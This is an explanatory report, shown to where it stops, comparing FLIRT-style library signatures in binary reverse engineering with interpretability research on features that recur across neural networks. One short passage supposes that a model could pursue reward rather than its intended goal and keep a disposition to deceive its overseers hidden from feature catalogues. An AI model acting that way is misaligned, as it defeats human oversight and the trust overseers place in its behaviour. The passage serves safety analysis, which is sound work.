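# Why Library Signatures Work: Copied Code, Convergent Features and the Parts of a Model That Matter for Alignment

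## What is a library signature, and what would be its counterpart in a neural network?

A library signature is a stored byte pattern that reverse engineers use to recognise a known function in a program they did not write. Reverse engineering means working out how a finished thing operates without having its plans, and people do it to software to analyse malware, find security holes or repair old programs. Most programs contain a lot of ready-made code, which a tool can name automatically using a file of signatures, so the analyst can study the rest.

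Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have a similar job. They try to recover from a trained neural network the procedures it uses to turn inputs into outputs. They would like something similar to a signature file, a catalogue of known parts to look for in each new model. Whether they can have one depends on why the same parts appear in different networks. For AI safety, it also matters whether the catalogue would include a model's goals, or any strategy it has for deceiving the people who oversee it.

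### From source code to a stripped binary

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C. They choose names for its functions (routines that other code can call) and variables (places to keep a value). A processor cannot run this text, so a compiler translates it into machine code. According to *Overall Options*, a page in the manual for the widely used compiler GCC, this can take up to four stages: preprocessing, compilation proper, assembly and linking. The first three turn each source file into an object file, which holds machine code and a table of symbols, the names of the functions that the file supplies or needs from elsewhere. The linker then combines the object files into one executable file, or binary.

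Hardly anyone writes a fresh routine for printing text or comparing two strings. Such routines come in libraries, collections of object files that somebody else compiled earlier. With static linking, the linker looks up each missing name, copies the object file that supplies it into the executable, and fills in the function's address wherever other code calls it. Two unrelated programs built with the same library therefore carry almost the same stretches of bytes. (Dynamic linking leaves the library in a separate file, which the system loads when the program runs, so the program itself holds no copy to recognise.)

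Developers often strip a binary before they release it. The usual tool, documented in GNU's *strip(1)*, discards the symbols, including the names of functions, and the program runs as before. A disassembler turns the bytes back into assembly language, one line per machine instruction. In old 16-bit Intel code, for example, the bytes 55 8B EC become `push bp` and `mov bp, sp`, a common way to begin a function. A decompiler goes further and rebuilds something that resembles source code, but without the programmer's original names. According to *Decaf* (2026), after more than thirty years of research, decompilers can at least partly recover a program's variables, types and functions.

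Signatures restore some of the names. IDA, a disassembler made by Hex-Rays, keeps a pattern for each library function, consisting of the function's first 32 bytes with the variant bytes marked. A variant byte is one that the linker or loader changes, usually because it belongs to an address. One pattern in Hex-Rays' *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology* begins `558BEC0EFF7604..........59595DC3`, where each pair of hex digits is a byte and each pair of dots is a variant byte. This pattern is for the function `_registerbgidriver`. When it matches a function in an unknown program, IDA labels the function with that name.

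This can save a lot of work. Hex-Rays counted 58 library functions in a "Hello, world!" program built with one compiler, and only one function written by the programmer. In real programs, it found that library functions made up about half of the total on average. Those figures date from when people still wrote for MS-DOS and OS/2, and the share must vary a good deal with the language and how the program is linked. Hex-Rays still develops the technique. Its *Overview* describes a new signature format in IDA 9.5 and regularly updated bundles of signatures for Go, Rust and C++.

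A signature supplies a function's name and perhaps a comment. Hex-Rays did not aim to supply anything about the function's arguments or behaviour. That information comes from the people who wrote and documented the library. O'Reilly's *Library Recognition Using FLIRT Signatures*, a chapter of a handbook on IDA, argues that analysts don't want to spend time working out a function that a manual page already explains. They want to read the code that the signatures leave unnamed.

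### What a network has in place of code

The comparison between the two fields comes from Chris Olah, one of the first people to try to reverse engineer neural networks systematically. His informal note of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares this work to reverse engineering a compiled program. In its table of parallels, the binary corresponds to the network's parameters, the processor to its architecture, the contents of memory to its activations, and a variable to a neuron or a feature.

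Most of a network's parameters are weights, numbers that set how strongly each unit (or neuron) in one layer affects the units in the next. After training, they stay the same for every input. Activations are the values the neurons take for a particular input, so they change with every sentence or picture. The architecture is the number and kinds of layers and how they are connected.

Training produces a network's weights by starting from random values and adjusting them in many small steps to reduce the network's error on its training examples. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The same recipe with a different seed produces different weights. Language models first go through pretraining, where they learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. The result is called the base model. Developers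 then fine-tune it by continuing to train its weights on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Olah (2023) pointed out in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that software goes from a plan to source code to a binary, whereas a network goes straight from a training objective to parameters, without any source code.

Olah argues in his 2022 note for reading a model's parameters rather than just testing the model, because the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of it. A programmer with an unknown binary has the same problem and solves it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. But an instruction such as "add 5 to x" is meaningless to a reader who does not know what x stands for, and the equivalent of learning this for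 a network is finding its features.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, and researchers usually model it as a direction in the activations. Suppose a layer has n neurons with activations h₁, …, hₙ on some input. A direction is a list of n coefficients d₁, …, dₙ, and the strength of the feature on that input is the weighted sum h₁d₁ + … + hₙdₙ. If a feature has its own neuron, every coefficient but one is zero. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found many such neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, including detectors for curves at a given angle and one for dog heads in any pose. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which they attributed to superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, and the overlap causes little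 interference as long as the features seldom occur together.

A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. If a feature is like a variable, a circuit is the closest thing a network has to a function. For example, one car detector in InceptionV1 uses window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors in the lower part, and Olah and colleagues could see that arrangement in the weights.

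Superposition makes features hard to find by looking at single neurons, so researchers commonly use two other tools. One is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In its simplest form, it turns an activation vector x into a much longer list f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then uses f to approximate x as x̂ = Vf + c. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|. The first term measures the reconstruction error, the second penalizes nonzero entries in f, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of V is a candidate feature direction, and a person or another model has to work out what it represents.

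A probe is simpler. It is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. They have to pick the property in advance and supply labelled examples. The main weakness of the method, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, is that a successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether or how the model uses it.

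A function in a binary is a definite stretch of code, but "feature" has no settled definition, and Olah admitted that a satisfying one is surprisingly hard to give. Defining it as a property people can articulate excludes features that nobody understands yet, while defining it as any function of the input includes arbitrary mixtures, such as a detector for "car or cat". Olah leaned towards defining features as the "independent units" into which a representation can be decomposed, but conceded that this is fuzzy.

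### Looking for known parts

Olah's table has no row for library functions. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, came closer to the idea in December 2022 in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a write-up of a conversation with the reverse engineer Itay Yona. Nanda drew from it a plan to work out how a small model implements some behaviour, distil the fingerprints of that mechanism, and scan a real network for them. Nanda counted a hit as non-rigorous evidence. In a comment on the notes, Magin, who works on automated reverse engineering, explained that tools in that field look for patterns they can replace with one larger unit. A complicated run of instructions may turn out to be just `strcpy`, the C routine that copies a string. Magin thought that induction heads might be a first step in that direction. An induction head is a component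 of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and has now reached "Aunt" again, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Sally".

This sort of scanning is useful only if the same parts recur in different networks. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that they do: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This is now known as the universality hypothesis. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that they had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four families of image networks (AlexNet, Inception, VGG and ResNet). They also warned that two neurons in different networks can have correlated responses while detecting different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies. If the strongest version of the hypothesis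 held, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features", but if it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and study each separately.

Researchers disagree about how much depends on universality. Sawant and Krejčí write that without it the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed, while Olah and colleagues thought that research on circuits could continue even if universality proved false. In July 2026, *What, Where, and How* still listed the convergence of independently trained networks as a long-standing question.

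Matching is also harder to define for a network. Bytes are either equal or not, but a network's raw weights change with the random seed. Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that the numbering of a language model's attention heads (the components that move information between words) is arbitrary within a layer, though the layer itself is not. Two circuits might therefore count as the same because they sit at a similar depth, or because their parts are related in similar ways. A signature for networks would have to store this kind of information instead of the raw weights.

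### Copied parts, convergent parts and the residue

Biologists have long distinguished two reasons why different species share a trait. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Homology* defines homologous structures as those that derive from the same structure in a common ancestor, such as a bat's wing and a human arm. Analogous traits, such as the wings of birds and insects, resemble each other because they serve a similar function or arose under similar selective pressure.

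A *copied part* is one that two programs or two models share because someone copied it from one to the other, or into both from a common source. A library function in two statically linked programs is an example. A *convergent part* is one that two models share because separate training runs produced it. The *residue* of a model is everything in it that does not recur in other models. By analogy, the residue of that "Hello, world!" program is one function out of 59.

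We can use these terms to state an argument that a catalogue of network parts would be inadequate exactly where safety needs it. Any step of the argument could be wrong, and this report later tests each one separately.

1. **Signatures work because linkers copy code.** The same bytes end up in thousands of programs, so a pattern taken from one copy fits the others everywhere except at the variant bytes.
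2. **Separately trained networks contain no copies.** Each run starts from its own random weights, and no linker brings in a finished circuit from another model.
3. **A match between them therefore shows at most convergence.** Two runs arrived at similar parts. Nothing in their history guarantees that the parts agree in detail, as two copies of a library function would.
4. **One should expect convergence where training fixes the solution.** If the data and the objective leave only one good way to do a thing, every successful run will find it. If they leave several, the seed may decide.
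5. **Training may not fix goals and deceptive strategies.** A model that answers well because it has the goal its developers intended, and a model that answers well only because good answers earn reward, can behave alike on every training example. If so, training gives no reason for one to come out rather than the other.
6. **A catalogue of recurring parts could then name everything except what matters.** It might label a model's grammar, its arithmetic and even its concept of deception, while any disposition to deceive stayed behind in the residue. An analyst of software would be content with such a division, because the residue there is ordinary code that a person can sit down and read.

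## Why does a short byte pattern identify a library function, and when does it fail?

IDA gained library signatures in 1996, with version 3.6, according to Hex-Rays' *Unveiling IDA Pro 9.0*. Its method, FLIRT (Fast Library Identification and Recognition Technology), compares a few dozen bytes at the start of a function and then names the whole function, which may be thousands of bytes long. Those bytes alone would be too little evidence to name a function, and the examples in FLIRT's documentation show what else supports a match.

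### How IDA gets from bytes to a name

A compiler that translates one source file doesn't know where functions from other files will be in memory. It writes zeros where their addresses belong and lists these places in a relocation table. In an example from Hex-Rays, a call to the memory-allocation routine `_farmalloc` compiles to `9A 00000000`. The byte `9A` means "call the function at the following address", and the linker later replaces the four zero bytes with an address that differs from program to program. The operating system fills in a few remaining references when it loads the program. The bytes filled in at either stage are variant bytes.

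FLIRT stores a 32-byte pattern for each library function, in which variant bytes, such as those that hold the address of a call, may take any value. A simpler method would be to list each function's name, length and checksum (a short number computed from a run of bytes) and look up every function of an unknown program in that list. But changing one byte changes the checksum, so two copies of a function that call something at different addresses would not match.

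IDA has to check at every byte of a program whether a library function could start there, and a large library has a lot of functions. The signature file for MFC 2.x, a Microsoft library for Windows programs, contained 33,634 names. Comparing each position with each pattern in turn would take too long, so IDA arranges the patterns in a tree. Here is part of one, with the longer patterns cut short:

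```
558BEC
   1E
      078A66048A46...      _biosdisk
      B4
         1AC55604CD21...   _setdta
         2FCD210653B4...   _findfirst
```

All three functions begin with the common opening `55 8B EC`, followed by `1E`. IDA compares those four bytes once. If the next byte is neither `07` nor `B4`, IDA can drop all three candidates. The number of comparisons at each position grows only logarithmically with the number of functions.

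Some functions have the same 32-byte pattern, such as `_chmod` and `_access`, which both deal with file permissions. To tell them apart, the signature file also holds a CRC16, a 16-bit checksum of the bytes from the 33rd up to the next variant byte. This stretch is 20 bytes long in `_chmod`, with checksum 5F33 in hexadecimal, and 18 bytes long in `_access`, with checksum 9A62. Seven of the 32 pattern bytes are variant, so IDA assigns the name `_chmod` after checking 45 bytes, none of them past the 52nd.

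Telling `_tolower` from `_toupper`, which change the case of a letter, takes one more step. After the first 32 bytes, only three come before the next variant byte, and they are the same in both functions. The signature therefore also records a later byte, at offset 32 + 3 + 12 = 47, which is 00 in `_tolower` and FF in `_toupper`.

`_strlwr` converts a string to lowercase, and `_strupr` converts one to uppercase. Each passes one character at a time to another function and writes back the result. Their code differs only in the address of that other function, which the pattern masks, so IDA can tell them apart only by checking whether they call `_tolower` or `_toupper`. If IDA hasn't named the called function yet, it postpones the decision until a second pass. If it never names that function, the caller stays unnamed too.

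Every test fails to distinguish `_remove` from `_unlink`, because both delete a file using identical code, down to the request to MS-DOS that does the deleting. Hex-Rays calls this a collision. It suggests in its documentation that only artificial intelligence could resolve one, but it's hard to see how, since the bytes are the same whichever name the programmer typed. In practice, the person who builds the signature file picks one name or leaves both out.

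Anyone making signatures runs into collisions. *Function Identification in Reverse Engineering of IoT Devices*, by the security company NSFOCUS, describes building a signature file from the encryption library OpenSSL for ARM processors, which produced nine collisions. One involved three functions, `EVP_dss`, `EVP_dss1` and `EVP_ecdsa`. In that build, each function just returns an address, and the pattern masks that address. Choosing `EVP_dss` for all three would make IDA mislabel the other two.

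Hex-Rays considered a wrong name worse than a missing one, so its algorithm leaves out functions shorter than four bytes unless they refer to something that has a name. Hex-Rays also warns that recognising a five-instruction function that only returns zero would cause many misidentifications. Signatures for different compilers go into separate files. IDA identifies the compiler from the code at the program's entry point, which the compiler's maker supplied, and then loads the matching file. On the "Hello, world!" program from the opening section, IDA missed one function, which consisted of a single jump instruction, and misnamed none.

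The newest version of the method, FLIRT 2.0, arrived with IDA 9.5. Hex-Rays explains that its signatures also record which other functions and data a library function refers to. The original algorithm could use a reference only to help decide between two possible functions. Now, once IDA has recognised a function, it can follow the references and name whatever they lead to, including small helper functions that never had a signature, and tables and strings, which the 1996 version ignored. A pattern has to skip the variant bytes that hold an address, because the address changes from program to program. But once IDA has recognised the function, the address at a given place must belong to the same helper as in the library, so those bytes become informative. Older signature files still work in IDA 9.5, but they lack the references, so someone has to rebuild them from the original library to get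 this benefit.

### Why so few bytes are enough

Suppose that two programmers independently wrote a function like `_chmod`. They might declare their variables in a different order or check for errors at a different point, and the compiler would then produce different instructions. It would be an extraordinary coincidence for 45 bytes to come out the same. If the linker copied the function from the library, on the other hand, the 45 bytes are bound to agree. A match is therefore very strong evidence of copying, and one can put this as a ratio:

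odds of a copy after a match = odds of a copy before × P(match | copy) / P(match | no copy)

If one function in a thousand is a copy of `_chmod` and one in a billion of the rest would match by accident, a match makes the odds about a million to one in favour of a copy. (The figures here are made up, and only their rough size matters.) For the five instructions that return zero, if one function in a thousand is a copy of the library's version but one in a hundred of the rest contains the same instructions, the odds after a match are ten to one against a copy. The bytes match exactly in both cases, but the odds differ because functions that weren't copied are much more likely to contain the second pattern.

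Copying also explains why IDA can identify a whole function after checking only part of it. A linker copies whole object files, so it cannot join the first 52 bytes of `_chmod` to different code. The pattern therefore establishes where the function came from, which tells the analyst what the remaining bytes are. FLIRT 2.0 uses the same reasoning to name a helper function that it could never have recognised in isolation.

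Once analysts know the function's name, they can look up what people have already written about it, including the manual page, often the source code, the types of its arguments and its known bugs. The bugs can be the most valuable part. Carrillo-Mondéjar and Rodríguez (2025) point out in *Identifying runtime libraries in statically linked linux binaries* that a library's flaws remain in a statically linked program until somebody links the program again with a corrected version. An analyst who can work out which version of the library the program contains can look up its vulnerabilities instead of finding them again. None of this information is in the 45 bytes, but it applies because people studied the original function and this one is a copy.

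This reasoning can fail if someone has changed the library function or imitated it. A company might fix a bug in its own copy of a library, well after the part that the signature checks, and IDA would give the repaired function the same name as the faulty one. A malware author could also write a function that starts with the right 45 bytes but does something else. Analysts can accept this risk because most developers have no reason to tamper with a library, and a suspicious analyst can compare the rest of the function.

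### When copies of the same library stop matching

Linkers copy machine code, so FLIRT needs two programs that use the same compiled version of a library. The same source code compiled in different ways may produce bytes with little in common. A compiler that optimises for speed keeps values in registers where a non-optimising one stores them in memory, and it may reorder instructions or repeat the body of a loop several times to save jumps. A new version of the compiler may make different choices, and the source code also changes between releases of the library.

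Signature files made from a nearby release of the right library can be almost useless, as NSFOCUS found with a program that apparently contained OpenSSL 1.0.1l. NSFOCUS used lscan, a script that counts how many of the functions in a signature file appear in a program. Two ready-made files came from OpenSSL 1.0.1e, seven small releases earlier. The file for the secure-connection part of the library matched 15 of 573 functions, and the file for the larger encryption part matched 27 of 4,518. When NSFOCUS compiled 1.0.1l and made its own signatures, 247 of 600 matched in the connection part. These counts are rough, because lscan was plainly miscounting when it reported a match of over 2,000% on the encryption part. The ready-made files may also have come from a different compiler, so the change of release may not explain the whole difference.

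Inlining does more damage because it removes the function altogether. To avoid the overhead of a call, a compiler may copy the called function's code into the caller and then optimise the two together. For example, if a program uses `strcpy` to copy the string "/tmp/" into a buffer, the compiler knows the string in advance and can replace the call with a few instructions that write the five characters and a closing zero straight into memory. IDA then has no function start to find. The caller's code has also changed, so if the caller is itself a library function, its signature may also fail.

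The linker can also change bytes that are supposed to be constant. On 16-bit Intel processors, a "far" call (to a function that may be in another segment of memory) takes five bytes, `9A` and a four-byte address. If the function is in the same segment, some linkers substitute three shorter instructions, `90`, `0E` and `E8` with a two-byte address. These also add up to five bytes, so the rest of the function stays in place, but a pattern containing `9A` would no longer match. The `_chmod` pattern masks all five bytes of such a call, presumably for this reason. Linkers for small devices still rewrite instructions. Hex-Rays' *IDA 9.3 Beta* describes firmware for NDS32 processors in which some instructions are only references to a table that holds the real instructions. These references come from linker relaxation, a step that makes the finished program more compact.

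The usual remedy is to make more signatures from libraries compiled under the same conditions as the copied code. Microsoft has released a tool called RIFT for malware written in Rust, whose programs normally contain all their libraries. RIFT identifies the compiler version and libraries used in the malware, then generates FLIRT signatures for exactly those. Help Net Security's *RIFT* notes that these signatures work only on code very close to the original, so RIFT also compares the compiled libraries with the malware more flexibly. This comparison can take several hours.

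### Matching without identical bytes

Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering program from the US National Security Agency, has a counterpart to FLIRT called Function ID, which also looks for exact matches. In *Function Identification Threats in Embedded Systems*, Markarian (2023) used it on Zlib, a compression library that many programs contain. Markarian compiled Zlib 30 times, varying the version, compiler and compiler settings, then made a Function ID database from each compilation and searched the others for matches. Two-thirds of the compilations had more matches with their own binaries than with any other. The remaining ten must have tied with at least one other compilation, because none had more matches with another than with its own.

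So exact matching can usually pick out the right build when the database contains it. The ties also show that a different compiler setting sometimes makes no difference to the functions that Function ID can match. The comparison of totals doesn't show how many functions still get a name when the right build is missing, which is what an analyst would most like to know.

Since December 2023 Ghidra has also had BSim, short for Behavioral Similarity, which scores how similar two functions are from 0 to 1, whereas Function ID reports only a match or no match. The security company Quarkslab worked out the scoring method from Ghidra's source code. BSim first translates the machine code into P-code, a processor-independent language, and removes details that have no effect. For instance, an addition on an Intel processor sets six status flags, such as one for whether the result was zero, and BSim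 drops the flags that no later instruction reads.

The cleaned-up function is a graph in which each computed value has links from the values that went into it. BSim gives each value a number, or hash, based on the value's size in bytes and the operation that produced it. It then goes through the graph three times, each time combining every value's hash with the hashes of its inputs. After the third round, each hash depends on the calculation up to three steps back, so a bare addition and an addition of two shifted numbers get different hashes. Quarkslab found no theoretical reason for stopping at three, and the developers seem to have chosen the number by trial. BSim also computes hashes for the way the function branches. The result is a list of hashes, which BSim calls features (unrelated to the features of a neural network).

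Not every feature is equally telling. Nearly all functions add two integers somewhere, but few combine a shift, an exclusive-or and a write to memory in one particular way. BSim gives common features a lower weight, and it counts repetitions with diminishing returns, so that a feature that occurs n times has √(1 + log₂ n) times the weight of one that occurs once. If a feature f has weight a_f in function A and b_f in function B, the similarity is

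score(A, B) = Σ min(a_f, b_f)² / (√Σ a_f² · √Σ b_f²)

The sum in the numerator covers only the features that A and B share, while the two sums in the denominator cover all the features of each function. If each function has ten features of weight 1 and they share three, the score is 3 / (√10 · √10) = 0.3.

A score that low can still be useful. *Fuzzy matching with Ghidra BSim, a guide* (Bromiley, 2024) uses the firmware of a device with an ESP32 microcontroller as its example. Text in the firmware showed that its developers had used version 4.4.7 of a framework called ESP-IDF, so Bromiley compiled the framework into 994 object files and filled a BSim database with its functions. One function in the firmware contained no strings or constants that would help identify it. With the threshold at 0.3, BSim returned two candidates for it, both from the same file of networking code. Bromiley accepted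 `lwip_bind`, partly because the surrounding code belonged to a web server, where a candidate from the USB driver would have been suspicious, and partly because a comparison with the published source code supported the match.

This procedure is quite different from FLIRT's. At 0.3, most of the evidence is nominally against the match, and a person has to judge whether the differences come from the compiler or from a different function. Even a correct match may come with slightly wrong information. Bromiley gives the example of a data structure that has an extra field if the developers enabled support for IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. Applying a library definition that includes this field to a device without IPv6 would make the decompiled code confusing.

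Another function in the same firmware only returned −1, and BSim matched it to 454 library functions. Hardly any of these can be copies of each other. Many programmers need a function that reports failure, and there is basically one way to write it. BSim therefore also gives a confidence score, which is low when two functions match only because both are trivial, and rises with the number and rarity of the features they share. Hex-Rays solved the same problem by leaving out the shortest functions.

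Researchers have also trained neural networks to do this job. Such a network turns each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training moves the embeddings of different compilations of the same function close together. *Binary Code Similarity Detection via Graph Contrastive Learning on Intermediate Representations* (2024) describes a typical experiment, with two compiler families in four versions each, five optimisation settings and five processor types, which gives 200 ways to compile a function. The researchers switched off inlining to avoid what they called noise, so the experiment left out one of the main reasons signatures fail in practice.

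Their two test sets show how much the result can depend on the number of wrong candidates. One has 10,000 matching pairs of functions and 10,000 non-matching pairs, and the other has 2,000 matching pairs and 200,000 non-matching ones. If a tool accepts 99% of the matching pairs and 1% of the others, 99% of the pairs it accepts from the first set are correct. From the second set, it accepts 1,980 matching pairs and 2,000 non-matching ones, so just over half of the pairs it accepts are wrong. An analyst who compares an unknown function with a large library faces at least as high a proportion of wrong candidates as in the second set.

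*A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* (2025) comes closer to real conditions. For each of 1,000 functions, the tools search for another compilation of the same function among many unrelated ones. In separate tasks, the two compilations differ in optimisation level, compiler, processor type, or all three. One task enlarges the pool to 100,000 functions, and the study covers programs both with and without inlining. Its main measures are how often the right function ranks first or in the top ten, and the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the right function's rank. HermesSim and DEJINA did well in all configurations. Other tools had concentrated on optimisation levels, and the training data for one of these, CLAP, varied only in optimisation level and compiler.

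All of this work needs a definition of a correct match. In the 2024 experiment, two functions count as similar if they have the same source file and function name, so the tool has to recognise common origin even when different compilers have changed the code. If two people had independently written functions that do exactly the same thing, the pair would count as dissimilar, and a tool that matched them would lose points. *EXHIB* (2026), a newer set of tests, objects that the field has no principled definition of how functions differ. It separates cases where one source program went through different compilers from cases where different source programs do the same thing. In the terms of the opening section, the first kind tests for copied parts and the second for convergent ones. A tool could do very well on one and poorly on the other, and an overall "similarity" score would hide the difference.

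### Constants that every implementation needs

Software has its own convergent parts, and some are much more intricate than a function that returns −1. The best known are in encryption. The US government adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, and it now protects most internet traffic. One step in AES replaces each byte of the data using a fixed 256-entry table, the S-box, which begins 63 7C 77 7B in hexadecimal. Programmers who have never seen each other's code write AES routines that contain the same 256 bytes in the same order.

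They have no choice, because the standard defines every entry. It treats a byte as an element of a finite field, a number system with 256 elements that allows addition, multiplication and division. To find the entry for a byte, one takes its multiplicative inverse in that field (or zero, if the byte is zero), mixes the bits in a prescribed way and adds the constant 63. The entry for 00 is therefore 63. The inverse of 01 is 01, which the mixing turns into 1F, and adding 63, which in this field means an exclusive-or, gives 7C. If a programmer got even one entry wrong, the program would sooner or later produce messages that nobody else could decrypt.

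It's debatable whether this is convergence or copying. A programmer can calculate the table from the definition or paste it from the text of the standard, and pasting looks a lot like copying from a common source. But the origin of the bytes matters less here than with a library function, because an implementation with any other values would fail its first test against another program. The designers had some freedom because their multiplication rule depends on a polynomial of degree eight. They could have used any of 29 others, each of which would have produced a different table. Once they published the standard, everyone else had to use the same table.

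An IDA plug-in called findcrypt searches programs for the constants of well-known encryption methods, without needing to know the compiler or the library. NSFOCUS nevertheless prefers FLIRT for identifying a program's encryption methods. A FLIRT match gives the analyst more information. If FLIRT recognises OpenSSL's AES routine, the analyst knows the source code, its history and its bugs. If findcrypt finds the AES S-box, the analyst knows only that the program probably contains AES. The standard doesn't determine who wrote the implementation, whether it leaks the key through its timing, or where the key comes from, so the analyst still has to find these out.

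The standard also doesn't require anyone to store the table. It specifies the output for each input, and programmers can choose how to compute it. Many fast implementations combine the S-box with the next stage of the calculation and store larger tables that begin C66363A5, where C6 and A5 are the double and triple of 63 in the finite field AES uses. Modern processors have instructions that carry out most of an AES round directly, so a program that uses them needs no table. The release notes for IDA 9.3 show these instructions in a Go program, where Go's built-in library uses them for hashing rather than encryption because they scramble data well and run fast.

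A convergent match is therefore informative only about features that the shared requirement determines. The AES standard is unusually exact and specifies every bit of output, yet two implementations can meet it with nothing recognisable in common. Most of what programs do has no such standard. The next section covers whether a network's training data and objective can restrict its solutions about as much as AES restricts its implementations.

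### The code that stays unnamed

Library functions made up about half of the average real program in Hex-Rays' original count, and in some languages the share is now far higher. Microsoft's *Unveiling RIFT* (2025) compares two small programs that do similar things. The C++ program has fewer than 100 functions and takes up less than 20 kilobytes, while the Rust program has almost 10,000 functions and takes up over 3 megabytes. An analyst studying Rust malware has to find the attacker's own code among thousands of functions before reading it.

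An analyst can look for the attacker's code by naming the library functions and reading what is left, but this will include every library function that the signatures missed. Suppose that a program has 10,000 functions, of which the attacker wrote 100, and that the signatures name 95% of the rest. This leaves 495 library functions without a name, nearly five times as many as the attacker's. FLIRT is designed to miss a function rather than misname it, which leaves even more unnamed. Analysts have good reason to accept this, because a missed library function only takes some of their time, whereas a wrong name on one of the attacker's functions could persuade them not to read it. When Microsoft tried RIFT on the ransomware RALord, the tool identified most of the library code in the main function, according to Help Net Security, so the analyst had far less to read.

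An analyst can't tell what a program is for from the names of its library functions. Ransomware and a backup program may use the same libraries to list files, encrypt them, write the results to disk and delete the originals. They differ in the code that connects these operations, which determines which files are encrypted, where the key is sent and whether the program displays a demand for money. That code is specific to the program's purpose, so no library supplies it.

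But the names do make this code much easier to read. Hex-Rays compares analyzing a program to solving a crossword, where each letter you fill in helps with the next word. An unknown function that calls 30 other unknown functions is hard to understand. If 25 of them turn out to be routines for opening files, generating random numbers and encrypting data, the analyst has a fair idea of what the calling function does and can concentrate on the other five.

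An analyst who has worked out and named a program's functions by hand can turn the results into signatures with Makesig, a plug-in that comes with IDA, and use them to recognise the same functions in later programs. Hex-Rays' *Makesig* describes somebody who follows a program through frequent new versions and transfers the names from one to the next, which works as long as the compiler settings haven't changed too much. Because the developers have copied their own code from the old version to the new one, functions that nobody could recognise in the first version are as easy to recognise in the second as a library function such as `_chmod`. The analyst then only has to read the code that the developers have added or rewritten.

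## Why would networks trained separately learn the same features?

Programmers who implement AES separately end up with the same 256 S-box entries because the published standard lists them. Neural networks have no published list of features to copy, yet networks trained from different random weights often learn similar ones. The next section covers how often this happens. Any explanation has to allow for the trained weights of two such networks almost never matching. Two networks can have different weights even when they compute exactly the same function.

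### Why the stored numbers differ

Here is a network with one input, x, and two hidden units:

output = 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(−x)

The unit on the left has an incoming weight of 1, a bias (a constant added to its input) of −1 and an outgoing weight of 2. The unit on the right has −1, 0 and 3. A file that lists the incoming weights, then the biases, then the outgoing weights contains 1, −1, −1, 0, 2, 3. Swapping the units, along with their weights and biases, changes the list to −1, 1, 0, −1, 3, 2. Every entry is different, but the network still adds the same two terms, so both versions output 4 for an input of 3 and 6 for an input of −2.

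Putting the units into a standard order wouldn't solve the problem, because their scale can vary too. Doubling a unit's incoming weight and bias and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the output, since ReLU(2x − 2) equals 2·ReLU(x − 1). The number of possible orders also grows quickly with network size, reaching 3,628,800 for ten hidden units. A transformer, the architecture of most language models, has a layer of hidden units in each block, and *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that one can reorder each layer independently. FLIRT can skip a few variant bytes because the rest of the function stays fixed, but any weight in a network can vary.

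The blocks of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, which holds a list of numbers for each word. Every block reads these numbers and then adds to them. The stream can be rotated as well as reordered without changing what the model computes. Suppose the stream has two numbers, one block writes (3, 4), and a later block reads them with the weights (2, 1), which gives 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. Rotating both vectors by about 53 degrees turns them into (−1.4, 4.8) and (0.4, 2.2), and the result is still 10. *ARO* (2026) explains that the same holds for a whole transformer. One can apply any rotation to every matrix that writes to the stream and undo it in every matrix that reads from the stream, and the model's function stays the same.

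The one complication is a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each block reads it. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides the numbers by their root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't affect, but then multiplies each number by its own learned gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that if the gains are stored separately, one can generally only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. Multiplying the gains into the neighbouring weights makes every rotation possible again. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes the extra step needed to rewrite the older LayerNorm as RMSNorm.

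A rotation changes the coefficients of the direction that represents a feature. Sweeney found stable matches for only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates between models from separate pretraining runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5.

### Finding the rotation between two runs

If two runs differ only by a rotation, we should be able to find the rotation and undo it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried this on nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with 71 million parameters and a residual stream of 512 numbers, each trained from a different seed. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one version, applied it to the others, and scored the reconstructions by explained variance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The mean score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer and was negative in all the deeper layers.

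McCann then recorded both models' activations on the same batch of text and calculated the rotation R that brought the second set as close as possible to the first. The same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99 on the second model's activations after this rotation.

The rotation was about as large as a random one. The squared distance between R and the identity matrix I (no rotation) is 2d minus twice the sum of R's diagonal entries, where d is the width of the stream. In a random rotation that sum is close to zero, so the distance should be about √(2·512) = 32.00. The measured average was 31.99. Reordering the coordinates as favourably as possible only reduced it to 29.6, roughly the value expected for a random matrix, so the models differ by more than the order of their coordinates. McCann got similar results with a toy transformer of 104,448 parameters that checks sequences of brackets.

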